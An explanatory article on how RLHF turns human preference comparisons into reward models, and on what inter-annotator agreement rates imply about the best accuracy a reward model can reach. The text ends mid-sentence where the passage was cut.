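# The accuracy ceiling in preference prediction and what it says about the target of alignment

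## How preference comparisons become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A person reads a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices, fit a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method matters most for requests with no answer key, such as advice, explanations or poems.

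Two people who judge the same two answers typically pick the same one about 65 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models that developers fit to these choices often predict them with similar accuracy, which suggests a ceiling on how accurate any predictor could be with the information it has. This similarity doesn't explain why people disagree. If the cause is mostly carelessness, a developer can average out the disagreement, but if people want different things, averaging discards differences the developer might have wanted to keep.

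### Collecting the pairs

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two candidate answers. A person picks the better answer. Language models usually write both. The people who choose, called annotators, may be paid workers, visitors to a public voting site or users of a chat product who see two replies side by side.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives two reasons to ask people to compare answers instead of writing good ones for the model to imitate. Comparing two answers takes much less effort than writing an ideal one, and questions of tone, politeness and creativity rarely have one correct response. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT. Most readers could choose between the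 poems, but no program could check their choice.

The rating scale affects what annotators record. The public leaderboard LMArena has used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie, so annotators with no preference still had to choose a side. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

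Annotators also work from written instructions, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT, its 2022 model. They give pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. When instructions don't cover a quality, such as length, annotators have to decide for themselves how much it counts.

### From choices to a score

A reward model scores answers and is trained so that its scores predict which answer people pick. Developers often build one from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a given prompt and answer.

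The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number, here the gap between two answers' scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.15, the gap is 0.85, and the probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.85)), or about 70 percent. A gap of 3 would give 95 percent. Scores of 102.0 and 101.15 would also give 70 percent, since only the gap enters the formula. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and pairwise data cannot show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

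Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choices. This means maximizing the average of log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. If 70 of 100 labels on a pair favor A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, which is 0.85 again. Real datasets have only a few labels per pair, often just one, so the model has to estimate the likely split from similar pairs.

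As Liu and colleagues note, the formula assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. If 70% of them pick A and 30% pick B, it treats A as somewhat better for everybody and assumes that those who picked B departed from the common ranking by chance. The fitting procedure doesn't test this assumption. Lambert complains that one number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the layout of the screen.

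### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model to raise its score. In the standard version they maximize

expected reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of the model's answers. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's behavior has moved from that of the starting model, and is zero when nothing has changed. The starting model has typically already been fine-tuned on examples of good answers. To compute the divergence, one takes answers from the new model, divides the probability the new model gives each answer by the probability the starting model gave it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios.

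The number β (beta) sets how heavily training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. When β is large, the model stays close to that point even if moving further would raise the score considerably, but as β shrinks, the score matters more and the model may end up far away. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like. With too much optimization, the model can learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons, leading to a stage known as overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while people's actual approval falls.

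A small β has a large effect even when the reward model is perfect. The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give: the best new model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For any two answers, then, the new odds are the old odds times e^(gap/β). Take the gap of 0.85 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often:

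| β | How often the new model gives A rather than B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52 percent |
| 1 | 70 percent |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9 percent |

At β = 1, the model happens to reproduce the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, the odds against B are nearly 5,000 to 1, so the model almost never produces it, even though 30 percent of annotators picked it. Whether that is a loss depends on why they picked it.

No one computes this solution directly, because there are too many possible answers. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approaches it in small steps. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones a little more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the pairs, without a separate reward model. Its derivation uses the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it also assumes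 a shared preference.

Some recent training drops the penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes runs without it on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded rewards, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training on rubric scores without it. Without a penalty, the number and size of the training steps largely determine how far the model moves.

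### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. For mathematics and code, developers prefer to use a program that checks the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program is cheap to run and returns the same score every time. It adds that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only checkable rewards. Every prompt in its training data had a clear test of correctness, so its developers didn't need a reward model.

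Rubrics extend the approach to tasks without a single right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as breaking quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and a rule combines the results into one reward. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model's judgment replaces a person's. Developers can also reuse someone else's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open one for its RLHF stage and collects no new human labels.

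Preference data still has a role in training models for chat. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a general training stage that mixes checkable rewards with RLHF. The company then trains a separate "alignment teacher" for conversation, mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final Super model learns from this teacher and from others for reasoning, vision and software tasks, with the alignment teacher handling 20 percent of the prompts in one round and 30 percent in the next. This teacher's own reward also combines signals, by averaging scores on separate rubrics.

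Reward models are changing too. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, and cited evidence that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models. Its training data still included human judgments from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection and votes from the Arena site. Anthropic still pays workers to perform "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, while post-training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution.

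Rubrics and constitutions shift some of the difficulty from comparing answers to weighing criteria. Someone still has to decide how much brevity matters relative to thoroughness, and people who disagree about which of two answers is better may also disagree about that.

### Four explanations of one split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed. In one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer was 356 words long and gave a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The other was 53 words long, and its main point was that the choice depends on personal preference.

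Suppose that 100 people judge this pair and 70 pick the long answer. (This 70% is the share of people who chose one answer, which differs from the rate at which two people agree.) A reward model that learned the split perfectly would score the long answer 0.85 higher, predict that everyone picks it, and be wrong about 30 of them. The score gap and the error would be the same under four different explanations of why those 30 people chose the other answer.

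The simplest explanation is noise, meaning variation in one person's choices on the same pair that reflects no lasting difference in what they want. On this account, the 30 skimmed, were tired, or found the answers so close that they could have picked either. In the purest case, all 100 people are alike, and each has a 70 percent chance of picking the long answer each time. If they were asked again next month, about 70 would still pick the long answer, but about 42 of the 100 would have switched sides. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes this explanation.

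The 30 people who chose the short answer may instead have a lasting preference for short answers, one they held last month and would express again if asked the same question. Such stable differences between people in which answer they want are called pluralism. Neither group has made a mistake, so more careful labeling would not make them agree. A model that always gives the long answer satisfies the other 70 people but gives these 30 the answer they don't want every time.

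A third explanation for the disagreement is a conflict between objectives. All 100 people might agree that the long answer is more thorough and that the short one is quicker to use. They would split only when asked to choose an overall winner, because they have no agreed rule for weighing thoroughness against speed.

Finally, the prompt or the rating instructions may omit a fact or criterion that would settle the choice, which is called underspecification. Nobody told the annotators who the necklace was for, or whether the user wanted a guide to choosing or a quick verdict, and the rating instructions may not have mentioned length. Some annotators pictured a user who wanted help thinking it through, and others pictured a user in a hurry. If this explains all of the disagreement, adding one sentence to the prompt ("I'm in the shop now, keep it short") would lead nearly all 100 people to choose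 the same response.

Zhang and colleagues classified the necklace pair under verbosity, and they argue that most disagreements in the data they examined come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. But attributing a disagreement to length does not show which explanation is right. A person may choose the shorter answer because they generally prefer brevity, because the question seemed to call for it, or because it was the end of a long shift.

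The accounts also overlap because they describe different aspects of a choice. Noise and pluralism differ over whether a person's choice would last, while conflict and underspecification concern what produced it, and either can lead to a lasting choice or a passing one. If someone always weighs speed above thoroughness, the conflict between objectives shows up as a stable difference between people. The same conflict shows up as noise when someone weighs them differently in the morning than after reading twenty long answers. Gaps in the prompt can also produce either result, depending on whether an annotator habitually imagines a hurried user or imagines whoever comes to mind.

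The disagreement does not divide into four shares that add up to 100 percent, and no single measurement can separate its causes. Asking the same people twice helps separate wavering from lasting preference, but it cannot show whether someone who picks the short answer both times prefers brevity or is imagining the same hurried user each time.

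## What an agreement rate implies about the best possible accuracy

A model may be able to match people's choices more often than people match each other's, though researchers often assume it can't. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts picked the same side 71.4 percent of the time. The paper calls that figure a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. The researchers' own model reached 65.7 percent, and they attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But the accuracy ceiling for such labels might be as high as 83 percent, which would leave the model about 17 points to gain instead of about 6.

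The assumption fails because a model can predict an annotator's choice better than a second annotator can. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators pick answer A on some pair. A model that always predicts A will be correct for 70 percent of them. A second annotator picks A only 70 percent of the time, so the probability of matching the first is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent.

### Bounds on the ceiling

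Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks answer A on a given pair. Two annotators agree when both pick A, which has probability p², or when both pick B, which has probability (1 − p)². Averaging over all pairs in the dataset gives

agreement = average of [p² + (1 − p)²]

The best prediction for each pair is whichever answer more annotators pick, so

ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

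The two quantities are easier to compare in terms of the majority's lead, d, which is the larger share minus the smaller one. A 70–30 split has a lead of 0.4. A little algebra turns the formulas into

agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2

A lead is never more than 1, so squaring it can't make it larger, and the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. The upper limit comes from Jensen's inequality, which in this case means that the average of some squares is at least the square of their average. The average lead is therefore at most the square root of the average of d². Since the average of d² equals 2 × agreement − 1,

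agreement ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | 65 percent | 77 percent |
| 70 percent | 70 percent | 82 percent |
| 73 percent | 73 percent | 84 percent |
| 75 percent | 75 percent | 85 percent |

Two very different datasets produce the ends of each range. At 70 percent agreement, the ceiling is 70 percent if annotators are unanimous on 40 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, because a perfect predictor gets all of the unanimous pairs right and half of the others. The ceiling is 82 percent if annotators split 82 to 18 on every pair. A reward model with 70 percent accuracy has reached the ceiling on the first dataset, but on the second it still picks the less popular answer for a fair number of pairs.

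The inequality dates back to Cover and Hart (1967), *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, which studied a rule that labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar earlier one. With enough data, the two items are practically identical, so the rule errs as often as two independent labels of the same item differ. For two categories, this error rate is at least R and at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the smallest error rate any rule could achieve. Cover and Hart showed that no tighter bounds are possible. Solving the upper bound for R gives the square-root formula above. Devroye (1981), *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the result for every distribution of the data, using the same step from Jensen's inequality.

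Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this by simulation. Two simulated annotators labeled items at random, with identical probabilities, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, the model averaged 0.67 against the annotators' labels, while the annotators averaged 0.58 against each other. The model often still scored higher when the annotators had different thresholds or chose more consistently. It scored lower when it lacked a variable that had a large enough effect on the annotators' choices. Reward models may well lack such variables, so it would also be unsurprising for one to score below the agreement rate.

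The mistaken belief that models cannot beat the agreement rate has done some harm. Richie and colleagues recount that one group built a new dataset of word similarities in 2015 partly because models had reached the agreement rate on the older ones. Researchers might still have learned something from those older datasets. By 2017, Boguslav and Cohen had found 20 systems that beat the agreement rate, but the claim that this was impossible kept appearing in papers and university lectures.

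The bounds assume that the two labels on a pair come from annotators drawn independently from one pool, and that the test labels come from the same pool and the same kind of pairs. Both ends of the range rise if annotators confer, because they then agree more often than independent judges would, or if the test set leaves out close calls. The formulas also exclude ties and assume that the predictor is given the two answers but not the identity of the judge. The ceiling is for a predictor that has the exact value of p for every pair, while a real reward model has to estimate p from limited data.

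### Predicting a majority vote

Many test sets combine several people's labels into a majority vote, which is easier to predict than one person's choice because dissenting labels are often outvoted. If 70 percent of annotators favor A, the best predictor correctly predicts about 70 percent of single labels, 78 percent of three-person votes, 84 percent of five-person votes and 90 percent of nine-person votes. With more voters, the accuracy ceiling approaches 100 percent on every pair except those with an exact 50–50 split.

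A model can therefore score well above the human agreement rate without understanding anything that people miss. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators rated 168 images, and two annotators gave the same rating 57.6 percent of the time on average. A model judge matched the majority rating 67.9 percent of the time, but it agreed with individual annotators only about as well as another human did. The gap is larger in *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific figures. Two human raters came within one point of each other 71.5 percent of the time, while a model came within one point of the average human rating 93.4 percent of the time. The paper warns against reading such results as superhuman, because the two percentages measure different things.

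Comparing two majority votes doesn't give the ceiling either. *UrbanAlign* (2026) studies judgments of which of two street scenes looks safer, livelier or more beautiful. The researchers repeatedly split the voters into two groups and used the average rate at which the groups' majorities matched, 83.5 percent, as the human ceiling. On safety, their system scored 81.8 percent against a supposed ceiling of 81.6, and they suggest that the category is fully solved. But half the voters are a noisy predictor of the other half, for the same reason that one annotator is a noisy predictor of another.

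A model can also score well against majority votes even if many people would object to its choices. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined classifiers that detect toxic comments. Published models reached 0.95 on ROC AUC, which is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen toxic comment above a harmless one. But a hypothetical perfect classifier that always gives the majority's label scored only 0.73 when tested against estimates of each annotator's own stable opinion. Which figure matters depends on whether a developer wants to know what most people think or how many people a decision will satisfy.

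### Disagreement within and between people

Asking people to judge the same pairs twice makes it possible to measure how much of their disagreement is wavering. Test-retest agreement is the share of pairs on which an annotator makes the same choice on a second occasion. It divides total disagreement into two parts:

1 − agreement = (1 − test-retest) + (test-retest − agreement)

The part in the first bracket is how often people disagree with themselves, and the rest comes from differences between people. If person i picks A on a given pair with probability pᵢ, they repeat their choice with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². Averaging this over people and subtracting the agreement between different people leaves exactly twice the variance of pᵢ, which is zero when everyone has the same probability and grows as people's probabilities move apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved the same identity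 in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula or any other model of how people choose.

Suppose that test-retest agreement is 80 percent and agreement between people is 70 percent. Of the 30 points of disagreement, 20 come from individuals' inconsistency and 10 from differences between people, so two thirds would remain even if one person did all the labeling. The average variance between people in the chance of picking A is 0.05, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

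These agreement rates don't show how the differences are distributed. Perhaps on every pair 91 percent of people lean one way and 9 percent lean the other, and everyone answers against their own leaning 11 percent of the time. Or on a fifth of the pairs people may be split into two equal groups that never change their answers, while on the rest everyone has the same 85 percent chance of picking the more popular answer. In both populations, people agree with their own earlier answers about 80 percent of the time and with another person's about 70 percent of the time. A developer would want to treat the two populations differently, because the second has a limited set of contested questions that the developer could look for.

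Repeated judgments by the same annotator also show how much a predictor could gain from knowing who is judging. The same bounds apply, with test-retest agreement in place of agreement between people. In the example, the accuracy ceiling is between 80 and 89 percent for a predictor that knows each annotator's leanings, and between 70 and 82 percent for one that sees only the answers.

The calculation works only if a person's second choice is independent of the first. Gordon and colleagues define a person's stable label as the one they would give most often if they judged an item repeatedly "without memory of each prior label", but real annotators may remember. If those in the example recalled half of their earlier choices and repeated them, measured test-retest agreement would rise from 80 to 90 percent. The same arithmetic would then attribute 10 points of disagreement to inconsistency within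 people and 20 to differences between them, reversing the original proportions. A long delay between choices reduces this problem but gives people's standards time to change, and the calculation would count that change as inconsistency.

The repeats should also use the same pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a weaker check that uses similar prompts. The median annotator in one dataset gave conflicting scores on over half of the similar prompts they had rated, but some of those prompts may have differed in ways that justified different scores.

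### What anonymous labels leave open

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair and don't record who gave it, so they can't provide an agreement rate. Saravanan and colleagues showed that more anonymous labels wouldn't explain the disagreement. Even if there were enough labels to know p exactly, differences between people could account for any share of the disagreement, from none to all.

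Their analysis also allows that some annotators may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. In the gold-or-silver necklace example, where 70 of 100 people picked the long answer, perhaps only 40 people preferred it and the other 60 had no preference and split evenly. The recorded votes would be the same as if 70 people had firmly wanted the long answer and 30 the short one, so no statistical test on the votes can distinguish the two cases.

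Researchers could detect the missing preferences by letting annotators abstain, and the lasting differences by asking each annotator twice. Saravanan and colleagues tried both on synthetic data with three kinds of pairs, which called for averaging out noise, personalizing the answer or asking for more information. With anonymous votes alone, their procedure did about as well as guessing at telling the three kinds apart. Adding either repeated questions or abstentions helped with some pairs, but the procedure reliably sorted all three kinds only when it had both.

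Estimates for individual pairs require a lot of data, but an average over a dataset requires much less. If a developer collected 1,000 repeated judgments and had two people label each of another 1,000 pairs, the gap in the example between test-retest agreement and agreement between people would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 4 points. That is small enough to distinguish a 10-point gap from no gap.

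Testing each of the four explanations for disagreement requires a different kind of extra data. Repeat judgments give the most direct evidence about noise. To test for pluralism, researchers can use annotator identities to check whether someone who picks the short answer on one pair also does so on others. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes how scarce such data are. MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons, separately records two crowdworker judgments and two expert judgments for each pair, while HelpSteer2 releases combined scores without identities. Identities also matter for training because, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes, no method can recover the average of different people's rewards from anonymous choices.

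If annotators rate attributes such as thoroughness and speed separately, and agree on those ratings but split on the overall winner, that points to a conflict between objectives. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) presents a method for learning how evaluators weigh criteria from data that include both criterion scores and overall scores. The method assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Applied to peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, it suggested that nearly 16 percent of decisions would change if every reviewer weighed the criteria as the whole community does. On hotel ratings, it cut the avoidable part of the prediction error by as much as 69 percent compared with a linear formula, but the improvement was modest next to the noise in the ratings, and knowing people's weights wouldn't make their inconsistent ratings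 predictable.

To test whether underspecification is causing disagreement, one group of annotators can judge the original pair while another judges the same pair with the missing fact or instruction added. If agreement rises sharply, the omission was causing much of the disagreement. More context doesn't always raise agreement. In SciFigQual-Bench, raters who judged captions came within one point of each other on 50 percent of comparisons when they also had the text that cites the figure, and on 59.5 percent when they didn't. The figures differed between the two conditions, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the extra text may have given raters more to disagree about.

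### Ceilings computed in practice

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) computed two ceilings for a dataset of graphic designs. Two panels of five professional designers compared pairs of images from four image-generating models on nine criteria, including typography and color harmony. The designers were unanimous on 17.3 percent of the pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1 percent and split 3–2 on 46.6 percent. These votes imply that two designers on the same panel agreed about 58 percent of the time on average, so the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice lies between 58 and 69 percent.

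The paper's ceilings are higher. Zhu and colleagues describe the first, 0.741, as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula takes the average size of the majority among all five votes, so it counts the designer's own vote. Leaving that vote out, and scoring a 2–2 tie among the others as half right, gives about 0.60. A small network that they trained on the data reached 0.611. They present this as still some way short of a single designer, but by the corrected figure it was probably about level with one.

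The second rule assumes that a perfect predictor gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs, which gives a ceiling of 0.767. But a 3–2 vote may reflect a real lean in the wider population of designers, and a 4–1 vote can arise by chance. If five people voted by flipping coins, both of the paper's rules would give a ceiling of 0.69, although the best possible accuracy would be 0.5.

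Zhu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to individual noise on top of a weak ranking that the designers share. Their evidence is that the panels rarely produced cycles, in which a majority prefers the first image to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Random rankings would produce cycles on about 21 percent of prompts, and the designers produced them on 6 to 15 percent, depending on the criterion. They take this to rule out factions with opposing tastes, but two factions could also produce few cycles. If three designers always share one ranking and two always share the opposite one, the larger group wins every vote and no cycle can occur. On each panel, one designer also disagreed with the others more often than the rest did, across most criteria. Repeated judgments could show whether those two designers had unusual tastes or were just less consistent.

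The flaw in the coin-flip case affects any method that treats observed vote shares as true probabilities. Suppose the real split on every pair is 70–30 and three people label each one. They will be unanimous 37 percent of the time by chance, and the average majority share will be 79 percent. The method would take that as the ceiling, when the true ceiling is 70 percent. With only one label per pair, its estimate would be 100 percent.

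Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much the estimated accuracy ceiling depends on the method used. The main dataset consists of short texts that people labeled with the emotion expressed, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting one random annotator's label. Using the observed votes without correction gave 25.8 percent, while correcting for the small number of votes per text gave 39.1 percent. The tested classifier's error rate was 38.8 percent, which is 13 points above the first estimate of the minimum and slightly below the second.

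Inoshita then estimated how much of the classifier's error no model could remove. The estimates ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the method and on whether Inoshita first subtracted likely annotator mistakes. A figure above 100 percent is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign that the estimate is flawed. The only conclusion supported by every check was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. In tests on offensive language and irony, the estimates depended just as strongly on the method.

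Some researchers already report the ceiling as a range. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared neural networks with 864 people's judgments of how different faces look, and drew the ceiling as a band with a lower and an upper bound. Collecting more labels per item narrows the band. In Inoshita's study, the estimates of the lowest possible error differed by about 13 points for the seven emotion classes, but by about 5 points in a second emotion dataset averaging 8.5 annotators per text.

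## Agreement between annotators and the accuracy of reward models

The usual figure of 65 to 75 percent agreement comes from a few studies that measured agreement in different ways. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to choose between summaries of Reddit posts and trained an OpenAI model on their choices. The labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time on the training data and 73 percent on the final evaluations. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. For InstructGPT, two years later, about 40 contractors ranked answers to a much wider range of requests and agreed 72.6 percent of the time.

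Other teams reported different rates of agreement. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on about 63 percent of pairs of chat replies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 judges, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to the 80 questions in the MT-Bench test. They agreed 63 percent of the time when a tie counted as an answer and 81 percent when ties were excluded.

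Agreement is no higher in some newer datasets that cover longer or more specialized work. Experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time about long research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, and professional designers agreed about 58 percent of the time in the study by Zhu and colleagues. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports a rate of 59.4 percent for AI-generated video.

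| Source | What people compared | Who judged | Ties | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Trained labelers; OpenAI researchers | Excluded | 64,832, mostly with one label | Labelers 72–73%; researchers 73%; labeler with researcher 77% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Answers to users' requests | Contractors | — | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 answers each | 72.6%; a second group 77.3% |
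| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Chat replies | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | Excluded, along with the weakest preferences | About 320 | 63% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2023 | Answers to MT-Bench questions | 58 judges, mostly graduate students | Reported both ways | 721 with ties, 479 without | 63% with ties; 81% without |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, 2026 | Research reports | 16 experts with at least a master's degree | Two-way choice | 5,651, at least three labels each | 71.4% |
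| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Graphic designs | 10 professional designers | Two-way choice | 4,320, five labels each | About 58% |
| *IsoVRBench*, 2026 | AI-generated videos | Human raters | — | 240 | 59.4% |

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is hard to compare across studies because guessing alone produces some of it. Two people who guess between two answers agree half the time. With a tie as a third option, they agree a third of the time if they use all three options equally. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

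kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. On MT-Bench, 63 percent agreement with ties gives a kappa of about 0.45, and 81 percent without ties gives 0.62. So the difference in chance agreement explains only part of the gap between the two rates.

If annotators choose between two answers in random order, chance agreement is 50 percent and the formula for kappa becomes 2 × agreement − 1. The deep-research experts' 71.4 percent agreement therefore gives a kappa of 0.428, as their paper reports. For data like these, kappa contains the same information as raw agreement. The upper bound on the accuracy ceiling uses the square root of kappa, so both measures give the same maximum of 83 percent.

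Kappa can still change how good a dataset looks. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalyzed human judgments on MT-Bench and found raw agreement of 82.7 percent but a Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, of only 0.478. It warns that raw agreement can mislead and notes that 0.478 is far below the accepted threshold of 0.8. But on a balanced two-way choice, an alpha of 0.8 would require 90 percent agreement, which none of the studies in the table reached. Agreement of 82.7 percent on such a choice would also give an alpha of about 0.65, not 0.478. Perhaps one label was much more common than the other, or the two statistics treated ties differently.

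Kappa depends on the balance of labels because that balance determines chance agreement. Suppose a developer always shows a new model's answer on the left, and annotators pick the left side 90 percent of the time. Chance agreement is then 82 percent, so 85 percent raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Shuffling the sides would lower chance agreement to 50 percent and raise kappa to 0.70 without anyone changing their mind about an answer. A low kappa on preference data may therefore reflect how the answers were arranged as well as how the annotators judged them.

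### What moves the agreement rate

Excluding ties raised the agreement rate on MT-Bench by 18 points, to 81 percent. This removed 242 of the 721 comparisons, and the reported rates imply that judges agreed on only about 27 percent of those. The 81 percent covers the other two thirds, where both judges had a clear preference. If the judges had been forced to pick a side on the remaining third and had done so at random, they would have agreed on about 71 percent of all comparisons. That is close to the figures for OpenAI's labelers and the deep-research experts, so much of the apparent difference between these groups may come from whether the answer form allowed ties.

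Agreement also rises when the two answers differ more in quality, and the effect is similarly large. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80 percent on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with human judges rose from 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for badly mismatched ones. In *IsoVRBench*, raters agreed 59.4 percent of the time when they compared three similar video generators, but people were 84 to 100 percent accurate when the researchers had deliberately degraded one of the two videos.

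An agreement rate depends on how the developer selected the pairs. The deep-research team kept only the two best reports for each query, reasoning that a model learns little from comparing a strong report with a weak one. That choice probably lowered agreement. Training can have the same effect over time, because a better model produces more pairs in which both answers are good. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both replies had high scores. They explain that sophisticated replies are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores.

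Agreement also varies by subject. Among the deep-research experts, kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Raw agreement was about 75 percent for law and regulation and about 67 percent for the arts. Zhu and colleagues found that their designers agreed with one another about as much as people in older datasets who had ranked sushi and movies. People agreed much more about the quality of photo-style images. Within graphic design, judgments of typography and spatial accuracy contained roughly twice as much shared signal as judgments of color harmony.

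Expertise and screening have less predictable effects. The designers had four to ten years of experience but agreed less than OpenAI's contractors did about chatbot answers. The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test, but a second group from the same suppliers that hadn't taken it agreed more often, at 77.3 percent. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for how well they wrote and let them decide what "helpful" meant, which may help explain the 63 percent agreement rate.

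Developers can also raise agreement by keeping the annotators who agree with them. Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers feedback on their choices, retained those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, and fired the weakest. Labelers ended up agreeing with researchers 77 percent of the time on one set of summaries, compared with 73 percent among the researchers themselves, though the difference is within the margin of error. This kind of selection removes careful people with different tastes as well as careless people, and removing either raises the agreement rate. Discarding data after collection didn't help OpenAI's reward model. Its accuracy generally fell when the team filtered out low-confidence labels and didn't improve when they left out workers with poor agreement, so those labels still contained useful information.

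### Early reward models and the ceiling

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4 percent of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Figures like these are a major source of the idea that reward models have reached the accuracy ceiling. But 72.6 percent agreement is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 73 to 84 percent, so the match alone doesn't show whether the models had room to improve.

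One of OpenAI's earlier results narrows the range for its summary data. On pairs that several people had labeled, a single labeler matched a researcher's choice 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labelers matched it 77 percent of the time. If labelers had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, combining votes wouldn't have helped, because on an evenly split pair a majority predicts another person's choice no better than a single vote does. If they had split 83 to 17 on every pair, agreement would have risen to 78 percent. The measured 77 percent is close to that, which puts the ceiling for predicting one person's choice between about 80 and 83 percent. This assumes that researchers and labelers lean the same way on each pair. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors: if the true figure were 76 percent instead of 77, the lower end would fall by about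 two points.

Bai and colleagues provide more direct evidence of room for improvement. They trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on varying amounts of data, and found that accuracy on comparisons of helpfulness roughly followed

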